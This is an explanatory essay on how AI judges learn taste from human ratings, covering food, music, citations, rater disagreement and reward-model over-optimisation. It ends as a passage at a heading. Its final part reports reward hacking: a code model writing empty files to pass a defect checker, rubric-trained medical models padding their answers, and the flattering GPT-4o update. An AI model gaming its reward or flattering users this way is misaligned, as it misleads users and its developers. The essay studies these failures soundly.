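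Thomas and colleagues also estimate that the machine is about as accurate as a panel of two tasters. That estimate uses the machine's score of 68.3% on all the pairs in the collection, including pairs of products that no single taster had compared in the same session. The panel scores come only from pairs that tasters had compared, and on those pairs the machine was only slightly more accurate than one taster.

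It's also doubtful that this machine learned from the tasters in the way Goldberg's formulas learned from the psychologists. It combined two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, used information such as ingredient lists and photographs, with no training on the tasters' ratings, and scored 65.4% on all the pairs. A small Bradley–Terry model trained on the ratings scored 61.0%. The combination beat both, so the ratings helped, but most of the accuracy seems to have come from Gemini's earlier training. That training might have included reviews of the same products, but telling Gemini to ignore brands changed its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

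The machine's main advantage over a taster is that it costs less. A university panel of 20 people costs about $2,100, and commercial tests cost $18,000 or more. A company with a hundred recipes could use the machine to pick the ten most promising, then pay people to taste those. Thomas and colleagues didn't test any trained food scientists, so we don't know whether the machine could replace one.

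They based their comparison with the median taster on earlier work on smell, which had a clearer result. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict what a molecule smells like from its structure. On 400 new molecules, its descriptions were closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's were.

A study of music shows that the answer depends on the measure. People tend to associate high, bright sounds with sweetness and low, rough ones with bitterness. Spanio and Rodà (2026), in *Taste-aware music retrieval from audio embeddings*, trained small networks to predict people's ratings of how sweet, bitter, salty, sour and spicy a piece of music sounded. On 20 clips of real music, rated from 0 to 1, the best system's typical error was 0.13, while a single rater typically differed from the consensus by 0.28. They conclude that the machine estimates the group's rating more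 closely than an average person does.

That is true, but it doesn't mean that the machine is better at telling sweet music from bitter. The same system's correlation with the consensus was 0.66, and a single rater's was about 0.60, which is too close to separate with 20 clips. An example shows how the two measures can come apart:

| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
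| Consensus on sweetness | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | |
| A rater with strong opinions | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| A machine that always answers 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The machine has a third of the rater's error, even though the rater puts the clips in the right order and the machine doesn't distinguish between them. Averages of many ratings usually fall near the middle of a scale, so any judge that scores near the middle will look accurate. The real systems did much more than this, as their correlations show, but some of their lead over a single rater probably comes from keeping their scores near the middle.

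People agreed much less on another 20 clips, which a program had generated. A single rater's correlation with the consensus was only about 0.25, while the systems' correlations were as high as 0.56. The panel arithmetic predicts this pattern, because a machine that learns from many people can improve most on a single rater where individual ratings are noisiest.

### Learning from citations

A panel's ratings record what people thought at the time, but developers can also train a judge on what happened afterwards. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with research papers, using citations as the measure of quality. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Nobody has to hire raters, because researchers already record which papers they found worth citing in the course of their work.

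They built 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same narrow field and were published at about the same time, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. A language model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked the paper it predicted had more citations. Training rewarded only correct answers, as with other reasoning reward models.

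These are the results for the larger of the two newest models they trained:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers like those in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of biology papers from a separate archive | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
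| Peer reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test. The trained judge got 11 more pairs right per thousand, a lead that could easily be luck, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science. Still, training made a fairly small model about as accurate as a leading one.

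The judge saw each pair twice, in both orders, and had to be right both times, so guessing at random would score 25% rather than 50%. One of the smallest models scored 5.3% before training, presumably because it nearly always chose the paper in the same position. Training raised its score to 61.9%. Much of that gain must come from learning to ignore the order, which makes its judgements more consistent but doesn't teach it anything about research. The larger models started out better, but some of their improvement may have the same source.

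Tong and colleagues checked several explanations for their results other than good judgement. The judge might have recognised papers it had read before the test, so they looked separately at papers published after the original model's release. Training raised accuracy on those papers from 69.6% to 81.4%. The judge might also have learned which laboratories are famous, so they compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, from the same quarter of the year and the same narrow field. To check whether it had learned only which topics are popular, they paired papers with similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in these last two tests.

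The 88.5% result with peer reviewers is less impressive than it looks. Tong and colleagues removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, then kept only those with average scores in the top or bottom tenth for their year. In half the pairs, the two papers' scores were more than six points apart on a ten-point scale. In the NeurIPS experiments, reviewers disagreed mostly about papers in the middle, which this test leaves out.

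The study also compares the judge only with other models, not with people, so it can't show that the judge is better than a researcher. Reviewers' scores didn't predict citations among the accepted papers that Cortes and Lawrence studied, so people might do badly. But they might also find Tong and colleagues' pairs much easier, because the pairs had large gaps in citations, while the accepted papers were all fairly good. Someone could settle this by asking researchers in each field to judge a few hundred of the pairs, with names removed and no papers they had already read.

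Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train another model to propose research ideas. Three leading language models compared its ideas with those of the same model before training, and preferred the new ones 81.5% of the time. But they also preferred the new ideas 73.0% of the time when an untrained judge supplied the reward, so most of the improvement didn't require learning from citations. The three models were also judging which idea would be cited more, and nobody has carried out any of the ideas.

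### When the panel is wrong

The most serious objection is that predicting a group's judgements is good judgement only if the group is right. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves the errors that everyone makes. Goldberg quotes a warning from a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula that copies them will weigh it wrongly too.

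Suppose that half the variance in what raters share is real quality and the other half is a common fondness for length, unrelated to quality. The average of nine raters still correlates 0.87 with what they share, but only 0.61 with real quality. With a thousand raters, the correlation with quality rises to 0.71, but adding more would not raise it further, and a machine that learned perfectly from them would have the same limit.

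For some purposes, a group's average verdict is the right answer by definition. A company that sells plant-based burgers wants to know how they will taste to its customers, so a machine is right if it predicts those customers' average verdict. Similarly, a restaurant owner choosing music only needs to know how it will sound to the diners. But the machine can still have learned from the wrong people. The tasters in *TASTEBENCH* came from two American cities, and customers in Osaka may want something different from a burger.

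It doesn't apply to diagnosis, because whether a patient is psychotic doesn't depend on what the 29 psychologists think. When outcomes have been recorded, it is better to train on those. The formula based on actual diagnoses correlated 0.44 with them, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula that copied a psychologist.

Research is harder, because a citation is partly an outcome and partly another opinion. Other researchers may cite a paper because they built on it or because its topic is in fashion. Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's joint verdict of qualified critics, but anyone who publishes can cite a paper, whether or not they have the five qualities Hume required of a critic. The team also defines a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but counted citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest were about eighteen months old. Hume thought critics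 needed much longer than that to judge a work such as Homer's.

In one example from the study, the judge compared a paper about a training algorithm with one about making synthetic training data. It correctly predicted more citations for the first, partly on the grounds that algorithms last longer in a field where ways of making data change quickly. An experienced researcher might give the same kind of reason. But the judge's reasoning also included "citation momentum," which is closer to guessing what other people will talk about, and training rewarded both kinds of reasoning equally. The comparisons within one author's work and between similar topics make it unlikely that the judge learned only to favour famous names or popular fields, but Tong and colleagues accept that they can't remove every bias from citations.

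So their judge passes one of the six tests of a better judgement, predicting later opinion, provided that other researchers' opinions a year or two later are informed enough to count. Nobody has yet shown that it predicts them better than a person would.

In software, a judge can learn from how much trouble later programmers have with a function, which can also be used to test a maintainer's verdict. This is a better outcome to learn from than citations because it doesn't depend on whether a reviewer liked the code. A judge trained on thousands of such records could correct a prejudice that Priya, Tom and all their colleagues share, whereas one trained on the maintainers' verdicts would reproduce that prejudice more consistently than any of them.

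## Whose taste does a machine learn when people disagree?

A model that learns from many people's ratings drops whatever is personal to one rater. Dropping a rater's mistakes makes the model a better judge, but it also drops their lasting preferences, so it learns some people's taste and not others'.

### Two companies with the same votes

Suppose 100 maintainers at each of two companies compare two versions of a function. Version A is compact, and version B spells everything out. At the first company nobody feels strongly, and each maintainer would pick A six times out of ten. At the second, 60 maintainers always want compact code and 40 always want it spelled out. Both companies get about 60 votes for A and 40 for B.

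A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula gives A the same lead in both cases, about 0.41. If it always prefers A, it matches 60% of choices at either company. No judge could do better at the first company, because the maintainers' choices are close to random. At the second, the model always agrees with the same 60 people and disagrees with the same 40.

To detect the difference, the company would have to record who cast each vote, then ask each person again or show them another pair that differs in the same way. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, and neither would measuring the rate of agreement, which is 52% at both companies (0.6² + 0.4²).

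| Answers to two such questions | Everyone leans towards A | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 36% | 60% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |
| B both times | 16% | 40% |

Collections of ratings often don't identify the raters. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues note in *TASTE* (2026) that this is true of the public version of ImageReward, a collection of people's rankings of AI-made images. Anyone who trains a judge on it can't find out whether the same people were in the minority on every question.

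### Looking for camps

Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?*, tested how well one set of average ratings serves different people. They showed 165 new people pairs of photographs that earlier raters had scored for aesthetic quality. Each person picked the photograph they enjoyed more, or said they enjoyed both, enjoyed neither, or found the two too different to compare. The researchers counted the last three answers as a tie, which left three possible outcomes, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

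The old scores predicted 43% of people's choices on average, but this ranged from 29% to 58% depending on the person. Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's tastes significantly better than others'.

That may be true, but the range doesn't show it, because each person's figure comes from only 80 pairs. Even if the scores suited everyone equally well, chance alone would spread 165 people's figures from about 28% to 58%. A second batch of pairs would show whether the scores again suited the same people poorly.

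The researchers also looked for factors that might explain the choices that the old scores got wrong. Age, gender, race, education and first language made no significant difference. Together, all the factors they tried, including the content of the photographs, explained about 2% of the mismatches. One participant wrote, "I always pick the dogs," a stable taste that demographic categories would not reveal.

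In *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?*, Goree argues that even an average of many people's views isn't neutral. The argument doesn't depend on these figures. At the second company, the average is the view of the larger camp.

Zhu and colleagues looked directly for groups of designers with incompatible tastes. Two panels of five professional designers ranked sets of four AI-made designs by criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The researchers considered whether the designers disagreed because they ranked at random, shared a weak preference obscured by noise, or belonged to such groups.

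To separate these, Zhu and colleagues counted cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Random rankings by five people would produce a cycle in about 21% of sets. Zhu and colleagues expected groups with conflicting tastes to produce more, but the designers produced cycles in 6% to 15% of sets, depending on the criterion. They concluded that the designers were not split into opposed factions.

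But this test would miss the second company's camps. If three designers always rank the images one way and two always rank them in reverse, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. Another of the study's measures does rule out that extreme case. The average Kendall correlation between two designers was between 0.10 and 0.22, whereas such a split would give −0.2. The designers could still fall into camps that agree about most designs but disagree about, say, bright colours.

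On each of the aesthetics panel's five criteria, the pair of designers who disagreed most included the same person. That designer might have been careless or had a consistent minority taste. Nobody can tell which, because each designer ranked each set of images only once.

The study also tested nine existing judges, which agreed with the designers' majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Three of them had learned from other people's preferences about images, which evidently carried over very little. A small model trained on the designers' own choices agreed with the majority 61.1% of the time.

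Zhu and colleagues compare this with 74.1% for a single designer. But their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority, so five people tossing coins would score about 69%. Their figures imply that a designer agrees with the other four only about 60% of the time, if ties count as half. The small model may therefore predict the panel about as well as another designer would.

### Trained writers and other readers

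Groups with different tastes are easier to find when readers have different training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had language models and graduates of American creative writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers from such programmes and 516 other college-educated readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which a machine had written.

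This is how often each group judged the machine's passage to be better written (the top row converts the study's odds ratios into percentages):

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| A model trained further on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

On the first kind of passage, a reward model trained on the general readers' choices would score the machines' prose higher, and one trained on the writers' choices would score it lower. A model trained on the pooled votes would still score the machines' prose higher, because the general readers outnumber the writers eighteen to one.

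The trained writers seem to have been responding to something in the prose that general readers either didn't notice or didn't mind. They may instead have been defending the style their own courses taught, as Bourdieu would suspect, but they came to prefer the machine's passages once the model had trained on the authors' books. A program for detecting AI text recognised 97% of the passages the model produced before this extra training and 3% of those it produced afterwards. Among the earlier passages, clichés accounted for part of the link between how detectable a passage was and how much the writers disliked it.

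General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their kappa was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Both of the imaginary companies would produce low agreement, so the low kappa doesn't show whether these readers had weak preferences or strong, conflicting ones.

### A filter with a narrow taste

Most people affected by a machine judge never find out whose ratings it learned from. LAION, a non-profit that collects images for training AI, built a predictor that scores pictures for beauty from 1 to 10. LAION used it to filter more than five billion images from the web, and the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on the images that passed.

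According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made the predictor alone and used his own taste to decide how much weight to give each source of ratings. One source was the photography contest that NIMA learned from. The others were AI-made images and pictures containing text or logos. Most of these were rated by only one person, and just 18 people rated the logos.

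The audit ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a threshold that developers often use for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Nothing Greek or Roman passed either, so what looks like a bias towards western art may partly be a bias against photographs of objects. In a separate collection of paintings, the predictor passed 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, but only one of 762 by Picasso.

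Averaging probably made this worse. The researchers who gathered the contest votes kept every vote and found that the photographs voters disagreed about tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only the averages, which don't show how much some voters loved those photographs.

### Harder items or worse judges?

Newer judges also seem to do worse when people disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. They compared the average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. The scores matched the averages less well on answers that divided people and on answers of similar quality.

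Some of that drop would happen with any judge, because nearly equal answers are hard to rank and the average of 25 ratings is less certain when the raters disagree. A fair test would measure how much one person's agreement with the other raters drops on the same answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to another missing comparison in the same work. That work's best-known claim is that language models all give similar answers, based on how similar their wording and meaning are. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request passed the threshold for similarity even when they expressed different ideas. Their criticism applies to the claim about what models write, not to the findings about judges.

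### Keeping the minority in view

A developer can train a model to predict the whole spread of ratings, as NIMA does, instead of a single score. For both imaginary companies, the prediction would be 60% for A and 40% for B. The developer can then see that people disagree, but this method requires several ratings for many of the training items. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out that a decision-maker also needs to know who disagrees, which a predicted spread doesn't show.

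**Choosing a jury.** Gordon and colleagues train a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The developer then describes a jury, for example by setting how many seats go to each age group or background. The program draws raters who fit the description and combines their predicted verdicts. It repeats this with many draws so that no single person represents a whole group.

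If Amina, the third maintainer, had ratings from enough programmers, she could give eight of the twelve jury seats to newcomers and four to experienced maintainers. The machine might predict that nine of the twelve jurors would find the postage fix hard to follow. It could also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, so she could see how much the result depends on her choice of jurors.

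The researchers tested the method on offensive online comments, not on matters of taste. They asked 18 online community moderators to choose juries, which changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model's typical error in predicting one juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody.

Jury learning needs a record of who gave each rating, and often personal details that raters may not want to share. It works best when the groups the developer can name are the ones that disagree. This may hold for insults, which often target particular groups, but Goree and colleagues learned little about people's taste in photographs from their age and gender.

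**Learning one person's taste.** A personal model is a general judge corrected with one person's ratings. How many ratings it needs depends on how tastes vary. At the second company, one question is enough to show which camp a maintainer belongs to. Even if maintainers chose their own camp's version only 80% of the time, the majority of five answers would identify the camp 94% of the time. But if each person's taste is different in its own way, the model can learn very little from five answers.

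Taste in pictures seems closer to the second case. When Goree and colleagues fitted an existing personal model to 20 choices from each participant, its average accuracy on their other choices hardly changed. But the standard deviation in accuracy between people rose from 6.5 percentage points to 12.9, and chance alone would produce about 5.5. The model got much better for some people and much worse for others. How well the general judge had suited someone didn't predict whether the model would get better or worse for them.

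More examples may not be enough either. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), Bethi, Jhade and colleagues used five people's ratings of 477 paintings. They trained networks on about 140 paintings at a time and tested them on 99 others. These are the correlations between predicted and actual ratings:

| What people rated | Predicting the average of all five | Predicting one person from their own ratings | Predicting one person from the other four's ratings |
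|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty of abstract paintings | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Liking for abstract paintings | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Beauty of representational paintings | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Liking for representational paintings | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The networks predicted average ratings far better than individual ones. A person's own 140 ratings were barely more useful than other people's for predicting that person's ratings, and for the beauty of representational paintings they were less useful. Bethi and colleagues suggest that individual ratings are noisy, that 140 examples are too few and that tastes are idiosyncratic. Noise would limit any personal model, but a shortage of examples could be solved by collecting more ratings.

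Personal models also don't help when one decision applies to everybody. A music service can play different songs to Priya and Tom, but their project can merge only one version of the postage fix.

Some people who seem to disagree are answering different questions. Suppose the 40 maintainers who want everything spelled out work on a project that students edit, and the other 60 work on one that only specialists touch. A judge that receives a project's coding conventions along with the code could learn to give the verdict its maintainers want. Paul and colleagues' reward models are similar in that the user specifies which quality to score.

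For this to work, the training ratings must include the context too. LAION's predictor was trained on scores from the photography contests but not on the contests' themes. Voters had judged each picture against a theme, and pictures on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor may therefore give a low score to a frightening picture that fit the contest's theme exactly.

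Conventions take work to write down and always leave gaps. They also can't settle disagreements that have nothing to do with context. Priya and Tom work on the same project under the same conventions and still want different things from its code.

### Testing a judge when several verdicts are defensible

Developers usually test an AI judge by collecting several ratings for each item, reducing them to one "gold" label, and checking how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have no single correct label. The researchers found that the usual tests can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

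An invented example shows how this can happen. Ten maintainers judge 100 variable names as clear or unclear. They all agree on 60 names and split six to four on each of the other 40. One machine matches the majority on every disputed name but gets six of the unanimous ones wrong. A second machine gets all the unanimous names right but matches the minority on 15 of the disputed ones.

| | Matches the majority label | Average share of maintainers who agree with it |
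|---|---|---|
| Machine that errs on unanimous names | 94% | 78% |
| Machine that errs on disputed names | 85% | 81% |

The usual test would select the first machine, even though no maintainer agrees with six of its verdicts. Four of the ten maintainers agree with each of the second machine's supposed errors. A developer can avoid this by keeping the individual ratings, but somebody still has to decide whether 40% agreement is enough to make a verdict acceptable.

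### Who should set the standard?

Experts notice faults that other people can't be expected to recognise, such as the careless diagnosis in Szymanski and colleagues' study. They may also agree with each other more, as the trained writers did, in which case a developer would need fewer of them. But a publisher who took only the trained writers' advice might turn down books that most customers would enjoy.

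Users know what they want the product for and live with the result, so they have the stronger claim when the question is whether they like something, but a weaker one when the harm is hidden or falls on somebody else. The public has an interest when a judge affects people who never chose to use it, though a public vote would still leave out the 40%. LAION's filter affected such people because it helped determine which pictures an image generator would learn from.

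These claims conflict less if each group answers a different question. For a cookery website, food scientists could decide whether a recipe is safe, and home cooks could decide whether it's worth making again. The same division suits code, where security specialists can look for dangerous faults and the people who will edit a function can say whether they understand it. Dividing the questions doesn't help when two groups have an equal claim on the same one. They may then be in what Kölbel calls faultless disagreement, where neither side is mistaken, and someone has to choose which group the machine should follow because the ratings alone can't settle it.

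After choosing the people, a developer has to decide which of their responses to learn from. A reader may click on every alarming headline but, if asked, say that she wants to see fewer of them. Her clicks show what caught her attention, but to learn what she endorses, the developer has to ask her. Clicks are plentiful and easy to collect, whereas questions interrupt people, who may then claim nobler tastes than they have. Someone who asks for documentaries may be happier with the comedies he watches every night.

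One way to check is to ask people later, when they know how their choice turned out. A programmer might accept a machine's suggestion in two seconds because it works. Six months later, after editing it twice, she can say whether she is glad she accepted it. Asking later gives far fewer answers than recording every click, but the answers are closer to what she would want a judge to learn.

People can also directly judge the programs that score photographs. In *Aesthetic Phenomenon Problems*, Goree describes a camera app that has no shutter button and takes a photograph whenever an aesthetic score passes a threshold. People can try several scoring programs in the app and compare the pictures each one takes. They can also object to scoring photographs at all, which they couldn't do by choosing between two pictures.

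## What happens when a system is trained to please the judge?

A judge learns from people's ratings of existing outputs, whoever those people are. Training then uses the judge to search for new outputs with higher scores, and this search can find mistakes in the judge's scoring that testing missed. Perelman's students did the same kind of search by hand with their nonsense essays.

Suppose a machine judge scores functions from 0 to 10 and never gives a good function more than 9. It scores 999 out of every 1,000 functions correctly, but gives a 10 to the other one, a muddled function with reassuring comments. A developer who checks the judge on 200 functions has an 82% chance of finding no errors. She then has a model write 1,000 versions of the postage fix and keeps the one with the highest score. There is a 63% chance that at least one version has this flaw, and if any do, she will keep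 one of them. With 5,000 versions, the chance rises to 99%.

This judge is very accurate on ordinary functions but works very badly as a training target, because the search picks out the functions with the highest scores, where the judge's errors are concentrated. Anyone who wants to train a model against a judge therefore needs evidence about the outputs that score highest after a long search, which good results on ordinary outputs don't provide.

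Reinforcement learning carries out the same search gradually. If one answer in a thousand gets an undeserved 10, training makes such answers a little more common, so the next round rewards more of them. When the score keeps rising while real quality falls, this is called over-optimisation.

### A law for over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the real quality of a model's outputs at every stage, which would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people. They had it label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and used most of these labels to train much smaller reward models. They then searched for answers that a small model scored highly, and treated the large model's scores for those answers as their real quality.

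In the simplest version, a language model wrote n answers to a request and the researchers kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. As n grew, real quality rose at first and later fell. It followed this law:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in real quality over a single answer. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, which measures how far the kept answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The divergence is the average of the logarithm in Stiennon and colleagues' penalty. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain.

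If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = α/β = 5.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, choosing the best of ten answers brings almost three quarters of the possible gain at little risk, and nobody will ever choose from 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can take a model much further from its starting point, because each step begins where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found a slightly different law for it, R = d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than choosing the best of n, both to improve the answers and to spoil them, so the same d doesn't carry the same risk in both methods.

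They proposed the best-of-n law from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then checked it with up to 60,000. This makes the law more convincing than a curve fitted to all the results afterwards.

Random error in a judge's scores can't explain why quality falls. Suppose a score is real quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. The developer gets half the improvement that the scores show, but quality never falls. As Gao and colleagues point out, a fall requires some other kind of error, such as a rare fault that earns a very high score.

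The large reward model also made errors, so the experiment doesn't show exactly when people would notice a decline. But Stiennon and colleagues' summaries also got worse when the researchers pushed the training too far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a writer directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

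More comparisons make a reward model safer to train against, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. They conclude that the divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. As in the earlier experiment, a large reward model made the choices, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

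### Higher scores, worse answers

Studies from 2026 found over-optimisation when a model judge applies a written rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from 31% to about 28%, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

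A constant difference in leniency between the two judges would keep their scores the same distance apart, so it couldn't make one score fall while the other rose.

A more accurate training judge helps a good deal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model with a weak judge and with a strong one, and used a panel of three leading models to check both. These are the medical results:

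| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on answers from before training | 83% | 92% |
| Newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Change in overall quality on a seven-point scale, judged without the rubric | about −2.3 | about −1.0 |

The model got worse even when it was trained with the strong judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

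The rubric was mainly at fault this time. It's much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so the model learned to mention more.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how the scoring encourages this. Before any training, its researchers edited a model's medical answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

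Training then had the effect those incentives suggest. The small model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever," it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried.

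Training against a judge doesn't always end this way. In the same study, two model judges working without a rubric compared creative and other writing from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's work in at least 98% of pairs. No people made that comparison, and model judges may share a bias toward polished prose, so it isn't clear how many readers would agree.

### Empty code and a flattering chatbot

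*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was rewarded when a program that inspects code found no defects in its output. In early experiments, the model learned to write empty code or only comments. The program's result was correct, because an empty file contains no defects, but the reward didn't require the code to do anything.

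The researchers later compared different rewards on a set of programming problems. Here, a defect means something like a missing type annotation (a note of what kind of value a variable holds) or a mismatch between types. These are the results for their smallest model:

| What earned the reward | Passes its tests | Has no defects | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 20% | 22% | 5% |
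| Passing tests | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| Having no defects | 4% | 99.8% | 4% |
| Both | 31% | 96% | 29% |

The one-sided reward harmed the largest model much less. After training only to avoid defects, it passed the tests on 56% of problems, down from 59%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that people's reactions can be an unreliable measure of quality. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

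According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

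The tests before release didn't catch the problem. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The results looked good, but a test that relies on thumbs-up ratings will tend to miss a fault caused by training on them. None of the company's other pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

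OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### How a bias becomes a target

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

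score = real quality + the judge's biases + noise

Noise in the judge's scores pushes a model in a different direction each time, so much of it cancels over thousands of answers. A bias always pushes the same way, so training strengthens whatever feature the judge favours. How much damage this does depends on whether the model can control that feature.

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. This can ruin a measurement, as it apparently did for one small model in Tong and colleagues' citation study. But a model in training has no control over where its answer appears. If the developer shuffles the order, the bias makes some verdicts useless but doesn't train the model toward any particular behaviour.

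A model can always write more, so length is an easy target. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for example, favoured longer summaries more than people did. Singhal and colleagues, cited by Kadam, found that when developers trained models on human feedback, most of the improvement in reward came from longer answers.

Correcting for length helps less than one might expect. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shortened the trained model's answers by 42%, its score on the doctors' criteria hardly changed. The model had learned to earn points by giving minor advice, which can also fit in a shorter answer.

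Patwardhan and colleagues suspected that their grader favoured work from its own family of models. Training can create a similar problem even if the judge and the model are unrelated, because the model learns to write whatever the judge passes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge sometimes passed answers that an unrelated judge failed. This happened on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards. Any judge related to the training judge would therefore have understated the damage.

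A system can also exploit a judge without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that this happens when developers choose among outputs or rewrite a model's instructions to raise its score. It cites work by Wahi in which a system passed 68.1% of 47 contract-analysis cases normally and 100% when it exploited the judge.

Judges also make mistakes that have little to do with style. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that a training judge had wrongly passed. About a third asked for several things, and the answer had supplied only some of them. For example, if a rubric requires a function to have clear names and no unnecessary conditions, a judge may pass the postage fix when it only renames `flag`. The strong judge wrongly passed about a seventh as many criteria as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

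### When everything looks alike

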